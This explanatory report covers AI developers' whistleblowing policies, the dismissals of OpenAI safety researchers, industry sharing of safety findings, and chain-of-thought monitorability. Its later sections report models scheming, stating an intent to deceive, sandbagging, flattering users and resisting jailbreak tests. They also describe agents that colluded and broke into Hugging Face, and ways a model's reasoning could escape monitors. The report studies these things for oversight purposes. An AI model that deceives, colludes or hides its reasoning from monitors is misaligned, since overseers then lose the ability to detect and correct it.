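The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Most items came from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and the institute added some about AI safety. It scored each item from 0 to 10 based on public documents and the companies' survey answers, with 0 where it had no information. The overall score is the average of five equally weighted categories.

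| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The clearest weakness is that companies say almost nothing about whether their systems work. Only Meta earned points for checks on the system, because it trains its staff. None of the nine companies showed that it measures how well its reporting channel works, has an outside auditor certify the channel, or monitors for retaliation for a full year after an investigation.

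The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks for this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6. But the institute may have been too generous elsewhere. It gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, while AIWI found no such process in the policy. It also gave OpenAI 10 for telling people who report concerns the outcome within three months, although the policy sets no deadline for safety concerns.

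A high score is also weak evidence of how a company treats its critics. A panel of seven outside experts graded the companies on governance more broadly, including their legal structure and past treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They especially criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

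AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the two organisations' criticisms are not fully independent.

### Lawyers and support groups

An employee who distrusts the company's channel, or is unsure whether to use it, can get help outside. A lawyer is usually the safest person to ask first, because these conversations are normally confidential and the lawyer's duty is to the client. A company's own lawyers owe that duty to the company, so the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to be wary of internal channels that a legal department runs.

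An independent lawyer can work out which statute covers a concern and how to keep records without breaking the law. For the pathogen warning, the lawyer would ask where the tester works, whether OpenAI has broken any rule, and whether the tester's job makes them a covered employee under SB 53. The answers could determine whether the tester should write to the Attorney General or first look for a breach to report. The lawyer would also check whether the tester's contracts let the company take back equity.

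Support groups help people find and afford such advice. The Signals Network connects technology whistleblowers with lawyers and can also help with security, psychological support and the press. AIWI's Contact Hub directs insiders to specialist nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and its Defense Grants provide money. These groups can reduce the cost of reporting, but they can't replace a salary from a frontier developer or prevent a dismissal.

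### Asking an expert anonymously

Some insiders need technical advice more than legal advice. A security engineer may notice a model behaving strangely in tests but not know whether specialists would consider it dangerous. Asking a colleague could alert the company, and describing the results to a friend at another developer could break a confidentiality agreement.

AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for this situation. The insider asks a question on a secure platform without giving their name or any confidential information. The insider and AIWI then choose independent experts, who answer through the platform. The engineer could ask, for example, which tests would distinguish a harmless fault from an attempt to deceive the testers, without naming the model or describing its results.

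The experts' answer might show that the engineer's concern was mistaken. If the experts shared the concern, their answer could later help the engineer show that the belief was reasonable. But a question that reveals nothing confidential may be too general for a useful answer. Adding detail makes the answer better but the engineer easier to identify, especially if few people have seen the behaviour. A court might also order the experts to disclose what they were asked, because they are not the engineer's lawyers.

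### Reports that wait for a second reporter

Services that researchers call information escrows help employees who fear being the only person to complain. An employee deposits an encrypted report, which the service holds until someone else reports the same matter. It can then put the two people in touch, or let a lawyer approach them about acting together. Psst.org, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, offers a digital safe that works similarly.

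Two employees who come forward together are harder to dismiss as disgruntled, and each can support the other's account. The deposit also records the concern at the time of the events, before anyone could accuse the reporter of inventing it after a bad performance review. If no second employee comes forward, the first has not had to confront the company.

Waiting is also the method's main weakness. Only three or four people may know about a failed safety test, and the others may never make a deposit. A report about a model due out next month could still be held when the model is released. Two people who heard the same rumour could also appear to confirm each other. The method therefore works better for a pattern that many people can see, such as a company repeatedly rushing its tests, than for a single urgent danger.

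Depositing a confidential document could breach a contract or expose a trade secret. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may not apply if a nonprofit's technical staff can read the deposit or if the danger doesn't involve illegal conduct.

### Is it safer to report inside the company first?

Critics of internal channels argue that they let a company learn about a problem early and act against the employee who found it. Before any regulator knows about the problem, managers could remove the employee from the project, restrict their access to the results or ask colleagues to document the employee's mistakes. AIWI reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented, the person had first reported internally.

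That figure does not measure the risk of reporting internally, because most whistleblowers start inside the company and would make up most retaliation cases even if doing so carried no extra risk. The SEC also keeps its informants' names confidential, and employers cannot retaliate against someone they do not know about. People who reported internally make up 95% of retaliation cases but 75% of award winners, which suggests some additional risk, though the two figures describe different groups of people.

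A stronger argument for caution is that the company controls the whole process. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI has policed its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. They point to its dismissal of the three safety researchers, who deny mishandling sensitive information. Whoever is right, OpenAI decided what counted as mishandling and what the penalty would be.

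One advantage of reporting internally is that the people who can delay a release work at the company and already understand the model. They can look at the results the same day, while the EU's AI Office may take three months to give feedback. An internal report also keeps details of a dangerous weakness among people who already have access to them, which matters if the report explains how to get past a model's safeguards.

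Staff seem to prefer to start inside too. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before approaching the press or legislators. These cases don't show how often internal channels fail, because journalists rarely meet the people whose managers listened. Many employees also don't know which outside body would want their report, so they may start inside for lack of an alternative rather than by preference.

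The choice between reporting inside and outside the company depends largely on whether its leaders already know about the problem. If a tester finds a fault that management has missed and would want to fix, an internal report is probably the quickest way to get it fixed. If leaders have seen the results and decided to release the model anyway, the compliance team may only confirm that the right people made the decision. An outside authority is then the only recipient that has not already accepted the risk.

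An employee can also report a concern both inside and outside the company, as OpenAI's policy allows. If the concern involves securities fraud, also reporting it to the SEC secures the Dodd-Frank Act's protection. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. The lawyer can help the employee decide which report to make first and keep a dated copy of each. If the company later dismisses the employee, the copies make it harder to claim that the warning came after the dismissal.

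## What has happened to AI employees who raised concerns?

Most of the public cases since 2024 come from OpenAI. The company dismissed safety staff in April 2024, in January 2026 and around 1 October 2026. Each time, it gave a reason other than the employees' safety concerns, and at least one dismissed employee disputed that reason. OpenAI has published little of its evidence, so outsiders mostly have to compare conflicting accounts.

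### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. OpenAI had investigated internally, but Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, the report also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, so internal politics may also have been a motive.

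Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company formally warned him for doing so. The alleged leak concerned a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for more advanced AI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he considered sensitive. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him it would only have warned him for this if he had not also sent the security memo to the board.

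OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that Leopold Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. Most details of the case come from Aschenbrenner alone, as the blogger thezvi acknowledged in *OpenAI #8* ("at least according to Leopold").

Both sides agree that he shared something with outsiders, but they dispute whether OpenAI would have fired him for that alone. His memo also went internally to the board, but California's general whistleblower law might not have protected it because it described weak security and no obvious violation of the law. An employee who wrote the same memo today would have a better chance of protection, because security that fell short of the company's published safety framework would violate SB 53.

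### The safety executive who opposed a product launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns weeks earlier. The product was a version of ChatGPT that would write erotica, the Wall Street Journal reported in February. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). The company also said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

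The timing looks suspicious but proves little, because a colleague can complain about discrimination at any time and the company then has to look into it. If the complaint was genuine, OpenAI had good reason to act and to keep the details private, but that privacy would also protect it from having to show its evidence if the complaint was a pretext.

Even if she could prove that OpenAI fired her for objecting, she might not have a whistleblower case. SB 53 would not cover her warning, because nobody expected the product to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. California's general whistleblower law would protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break a law, such as one that keeps sexual material away from children.

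### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and twenty House Democrats cited it in a letter to OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

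The two employees were probably right. On 29 October OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Its engineers already knew what had gone wrong when they ran the replay, but even a few hours' warning might have been enough to stop the agents.

There is no sign that OpenAI punished either employee. The warnings failed because the people who received them put the schedule first. An anonymous report under SB 53 might have had more effect, because it would have reached OpenAI's directors. OpenAI also did not tell Congress about the warnings. Representative Greg Casar of Texas had already written to the company about its security, but its reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings.

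The public learned about these two employees' warnings because a disaster followed. If the executives had slowed the tests and fixed the monitoring, there might have been no breach, and newspapers would have had no reason to report the warnings. Most successful warnings probably go unreported for this reason. The public also doesn't hear about concerns that people keep to themselves or complaints that are settled confidentially. The known cases therefore can't show how often managers listen or retaliate, or whether OpenAI treats critics worse than other developers do. Its staff may be more willing to talk, and reporters pay it more attention.

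### Resignations, letters and leaks

Employees who want to warn the public have often resigned first. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, left in May 2024 and wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about "core priorities for quite some time". Sutskever, who had announced his departure a few days earlier, wrote instead that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was "both safe and beneficial", according to Fortune (2024). It was hard to know how much weight to give Sutskever's reassurance, because OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it.

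Other resignations followed in 2026. In February, a researcher left OpenAI after two years because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and wrote in the New York Times that the plans had "a potential for manipulating users". In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that the leading companies were "gaming with our lives" by racing to build more powerful models, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

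Employees who resign no longer risk dismissal but still owe the company confidentiality, so their public warnings tend to be general. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter for this, since its signers called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. The criticism was fair, though the signers' confidentiality agreements partly explain the lack of detail. A regulator who read Coxon's warning would learn that an insider was frightened, but not which model or test to ask about.

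Current employees have gained some protection by speaking out as a group. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. No company could dismiss hundreds of its researchers without badly damaging its own work, and the signers disclosed nothing confidential. But an opinion about government policy is not a protected disclosure, so any single signer still depends on the employer's tolerance.

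Talking anonymously to a reporter can reveal much more than an open letter. On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised concerns about whether people could still monitor it. An anonymous leak also puts colleagues at risk, because a company that can't find the source may suspect everyone who knew. A month after the article, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked on the same problem, and they felt they had to deny being the source.

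### The October 2026 dismissals

The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak studied whether people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to notice when it plans something harmful. He was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped run its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. At OpenAI he worked on similar tests and on the Hugging Face investigation.

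Balesni, Wang and Korbak had all publicly criticised the industry that September. Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang said the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself was hard to overstate. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

The Wall Street Journal reported their dismissal on 1 October. OpenAI did not name them at first, but said three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken "the trust essential to our work". It did not say which outside organisation was involved. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). That could include details useful to a rival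 or a hacker, so OpenAI may have had a legitimate worry even if the researchers meant well.

On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to the three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. In the letter and in separate posts, each of them described the reason OpenAI had given and answered it:

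- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- **Wang** said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.
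- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter describes this as work he did in discussion with board members and senior executives, and maintains that he removed sensitive details before he shared any material.

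The researchers also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board. They said OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they could not respond. They wanted the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors and to explain how staff may work with outside organisations. They said the way OpenAI carried out the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak.

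OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach.

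Some evidence supports OpenAI's denial. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, so if the company wanted to punish public concern about AI, it had hundreds of people to choose from. Korbak and Balesni stood out for how much they dealt with outside organisations. The two sides' accounts may therefore be closer than they sound. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni for talking too much to safety organisations, both sides could be sincere when the company calls this a breach of its rules on information and he calls the dismissal punishment for his safety work.

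Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy. On 12 September, Sam Altman praised the idea of giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. At the end of the month, the company's president signed an accord at the White House committing developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI fired the three researchers. But a company can promise to cooperate with evaluators without letting each employee decide what to give them. The charge is more convincing if the researchers are right that nobody had told them where the limits were.

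### The Signal chats and the letter from Congress

According to reports in late October, OpenAI had checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had examined the breach alongside METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking the designs of its models. The researchers denied wrongdoing and said they had never given OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

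Disappearing messages look suspicious because they can hide a leak, but people who work on computer security also commonly use them as a precaution. Unless one side kept copies, the best evidence of what the researchers wrote is gone, so OpenAI may be unable to show what they wrote and the researchers may be unable to show that they shared nothing confidential.

The twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, sent their letter on 29 October. They described the researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer.

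### Did the law protect the three researchers?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI doubts that the researchers legally count as whistleblowers. He wrote, before the researchers had given their own account, that he knew of no law covering disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably should not be one. He added that OpenAI might still have been wrong to fire them.

An employee's legal protection therefore depends more on who receives a report than on what it says. In the same week as the dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. California law could have protected an employee who reported a monitoring failure to his office, but not one who reported the same failure to METR.

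The researchers could still have a claim if they had also warned managers or directors about a violation or a catastrophic danger. Safety researchers often raise problems with their managers, and Balesni was in touch with board members about losing the ability to monitor models. But a court would have to find a specific report that met the legal definition. General disagreement with the company's direction would not qualify, nor would their posts on X or any signature on an open letter.

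### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A worker who made a protected report must still show that the employer punished them for it. Employers rarely put that motive in writing. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, so he would have to rely on the memories of the people who were there. The managers' messages about him belong to the company, and he would normally see them only after suing.

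Employers can also have more than one reason for a dismissal. Safety researchers handle secret information every day, often under rules that change quickly, so a company that wants an excuse to dismiss one will probably find a violation if it searches a year of their messages. But employees who raise concerns can break rules too, and a company that dismisses one for real misconduct may wrongly appear to be retaliating. It may be unable to clear its name without publishing the secret it was trying to protect.

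Sayidali and colleagues see the difficulty of proof as a deterrent in itself. They argue that coworkers of the executive dismissed in January will draw conclusions from her case even though almost nobody can establish why she was dismissed. In October, Wang similarly warned staff who work closely with outside safety groups that they "could be next, without being told why".

### Two tests of cause

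Employers often have mixed motives, so a case can depend on how strong a link the law requires between the report and the punishment. Under a "but-for" test, the worker must prove that the employer would not have imposed the punishment without the report. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 2013 for workers who say their employer punished them for complaining about discrimination. The report does not have to be the only cause. If an employee's misconduct would have led to a warning, but an earlier report turned the warning into a dismissal, the report is a but-for cause of the dismissal. Aschenbrenner says this happened to him. If he could prove it, he would pass even this strict test, but he would still need to show that the law protected his memo.

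Under a "contributing factor" test, the worker needs to prove only that the report played some part in the employer's decision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses this test, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that workers suing under it need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. California's whistleblower laws and the federal bill S. 1792 use the same test, then shift the burden of proof to the employer.

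To see the difference in the October cases, suppose Balesni had told a director that an unmonitorable model would pose a catastrophic danger, and a court accepted this as a protected report. Suppose he had also talked to outside organisations exactly as OpenAI alleges. Under a but-for test, he would have to prove that OpenAI would have kept him if he had talked to those organisations but never warned the director. OpenAI could answer that it would dismiss anybody who discussed its work in disappearing messages. He would probably lose unless he could find colleagues who had done the same and kept their jobs.

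Under the contributing-factor test, one message in which a manager complained about both his warning and his outside contacts might shift the burden of proof to OpenAI. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired him for the contacts alone. A clear written rule and a record of dismissing others who broke it would probably satisfy a court. OpenAI would have a much harder time proving its case if it was still writing its rules during the investigation, as the researchers say. The answer to the House Democrats' question about earlier dismissals could therefore matter in court too.

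Korbak, by contrast, would hardly need either test to prove the cause if OpenAI gave him the reason he reports. But the law does not recognise METR as a recipient of reports, so he would have to identify another report, to a manager or an official, and prove that it also contributed.

If Wang's account is complete, OpenAI fired her over one email that she opened by mistake and reported within minutes. A jury might find that hard to believe and suspect another motive. But whistleblower law would help her only if OpenAI was retaliating for a protected report. If OpenAI fired her for her posts about self-improving AI, the law would not help her under either test.

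## How do rival developers share safety findings and test each other's models?

Mikita Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Yet AI companies regularly tell outsiders, including direct competitors, about safety problems when company leaders approve, mostly through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, and researchers at several companies jointly proposed ways to keep models' reasoning readable. All of this is voluntary, so each company decides what to tell its rivals and the public.

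### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that began in July 2023. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and a board of their representatives oversees it. The Forum does not publish the fee amounts. US tax law puts it in the same category as trade associations, although it says it does not lobby.

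To join the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, companies had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for managing them, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. They also had to support outside evaluations, fund the Forum for at least three years, and show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. The page does not mention any penalty for a member that later weakens its reviews.

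xAI is not a member, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. A trick that defeats the safeguards on ChatGPT may work on their models too, but the Forum's warnings do not reach them. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May.

### What members may tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope with their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

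- **vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and ways of corrupting the data that a model learns from;
- **threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and what methods they use;
- **capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act on its own.

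Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive from each other only for safety and security. Suppose Anthropic discovered a prompt that made its model Claude explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and sent it to the other five members. Google could try the prompt on its own model, Gemini, and train Gemini to refuse, but could not use it to make Gemini better at biology in general. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents.

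The agreement lets Anthropic send the warning but does not seem to require it. The Forum calls the arrangement voluntary, and its published descriptions do not mention a deadline or a duty to report, or explain what would happen to a member that misused a rival's information. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that the full agreement is not public and that outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

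Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange safety information confidentially, so the public learns very little about it. The Forum says its system protects members' intellectual property and complies with competition law. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also reported that the Forum had used this material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could have a harmless or harmful purpose, such as a question about how a toxin works. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any.

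Keeping the details secret makes sense because a published jailbreak is useful to anyone who wants to misuse a model. But the Forum could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings its members sent each year and how many led to a fix. The Bank of England already publishes a yearly count of the whistleblower reports it receives. Without similar figures from the Forum, outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or some only collect what the others send.

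### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Unlike the Forum's exchanges, this exchange was public. The companies published their findings simultaneously that August, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

Anthropic tested two of OpenAI's general chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which worked through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already available to the public. Each company reached the other's models through an API, the connection businesses use to build a model into their own software. Neither examined the other's unreleased models or training data.

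The companies switched off some of the safeguards for the tests. Many AI products have filters outside the model that block dangerous requests before they reach the model or dangerous answers before they reach the user. Switching these filters off lets testers see how the model itself behaves, when they might otherwise learn only that the filters work. But the results then overstate how often the finished product would behave badly.

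PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists the bad behaviour Anthropic looked for in OpenAI's models, including sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong), self-preservation, helping people with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic also tested for "whistleblowing", by which it meant a model deciding on its own to report wrongdoing. OpenAI tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and questions they might get wrong, and whether they would scheme, meaning secretly pursue a goal against the wishes of the people they worked for.

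| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more than comparable Claude models; o3 did best |
| Sycophancy | Anthropic | Every model except o3 showed some |
| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | The Claude models did well |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | Reasoning models generally resisted better than chat models |
| Factual questions | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less but made more errors |
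| Scheming | OpenAI | Rates averaged below 25%; reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest |

Neither company found a model that was severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures, according to the summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Techzine reports that the weaker OpenAI models were more willing to help with abuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

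Anthropic found o4-mini too willing to help with misuse, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* groups it with the models that resisted jailbreaks. Both can be true because a jailbreak test measures whether a trick can get past a model's refusal, and a model that is hard to trick may still comply with an undisguised harmful request. A buyer who read only one company's findings would have got the wrong impression of o4-mini.

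Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* explains that the scheming scenarios were deliberately extreme, to see how models behaved under pressure. A scheming rate of 20% would mean that a model schemed in a fifth of the situations built to tempt it, and would be almost no guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The models' written reasoning was often more informative than the rates. Some models openly stated an intention to deceive, while others deliberately did badly on a task or prepared a plausible excuse.

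Both companies acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial and that each knew its own models far better than its rival's, so an exact comparison would have been unfair. For example, a test that Anthropic developed on Claude might miss a weakness that only OpenAI's models have, or make those models look worse because its instructions differ from the ones they usually receive.

A rival is in some ways a better tester than the developer. It has expert staff and its own tests, and no reason to hide the other company's faults. Anthropic's finding that o3 beat its own best model is especially credible because it made Anthropic look worse. But testing each other may have made both companies somewhat restrained, since each knew that the other was about to publish findings about it. An independent evaluator would not have this concern, but it would still depend on the developer for access.

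The two companies called the exercise a pilot, but neither seems to have published a second round, and no other pair of frontier developers seems to have copied it. The tested models are now several generations old. Repeating the exercise with current public models would be fairly easy. Extending it to unreleased models, which worry safety researchers most, would be much harder because a company would have to show a competitor its most valuable secret months before launch.

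### Keeping models' reasoning readable

Individual researchers at rival companies also write papers together. The most important example is about a reasoning model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. A plan to cheat on a task often appears in this text, so a second AI system can read it and alert a person or block the action.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025) argued that developers should try not to lose this advantage. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, were also authors but had not yet joined the company.

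The paper gives two reasons why written reasoning can reveal what a model is doing. The first is that models sometimes have to write their reasoning out. Almost all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. To do a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is less reliable, because a model could stop if it detects that someone is reading.

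Several ordinary development decisions could make the text less useful. Korbak and colleagues worry about four in particular:

1. Developers train reasoning models heavily by rewarding correct answers, whatever the reasoning looks like. With enough of this training, the text could drift away from normal English.
2. A developer might reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive. The model could then learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and still behave badly.
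3. Rewarding good-looking final answers could have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning.
4. New designs could let models do long reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, leaving nothing for a monitor to read.

The paper recommends that developers create standard tests of how well others can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If monitoring became harder during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper does not recommend showing the reasoning to the public, because companies embarrassed by some passages might train their models to write something nicer.

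The paper represents its authors' personal views, so their signatures do not commit their employers to anything in it. It says developers should create the tests and publish the results, but asks them only to "consider" those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. The authors also had doubts about a firm commitment not to train a model's reasoning directly, because they thought such training might one day make the model much safer. They warned too that a model could reason harmfully inside the network while its text looked innocent, so a clean transcript does not prove that a model is safe.

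### The attempt to agree on limits

OpenAI followed the first recommendation. Its researchers developed a set of tests and a new measure of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes both. Pachocki and Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the joint paper, also worked on this one. Google DeepMind researchers, including several who co-wrote the joint paper, found that models in 2025 could hide their reasoning on difficult tasks only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from a person.

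OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. By the time signatories put a model on the market, they must give the EU's AI Office a report on their evaluations of it. The report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). This gives a regulator some of the information that the paper recommended developers publish. But the samples become less useful if a model no longer writes out its reasoning between input and output.

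That became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI found in its own assessment that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. Ryan Greenblatt, another author of the joint paper, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning. Reports suggested that OpenAI had deliberately accepted less visible reasoning for better performance, but the company did not confirm this. Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

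OpenAI therefore did part of what the paper asked by measuring the problem and publishing the result. It still released the model, which the paper allows because it asks developers only to weigh monitorability against other considerations. Koch and his co-authors judge the company more harshly. They point out that it released Astra two days after Pachocki's statement, and that it had failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face even after catching them colluding.

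Pachocki's worry about a race explains why researchers wanted an agreement between companies. If a less readable design makes models more capable, a company that rejects it could fall behind competitors that use it. So each company might adopt the design for fear that a rival will, even if it would prefer that nobody did. A joint limit could remove that fear, but only if each company trusted the others to keep to it.

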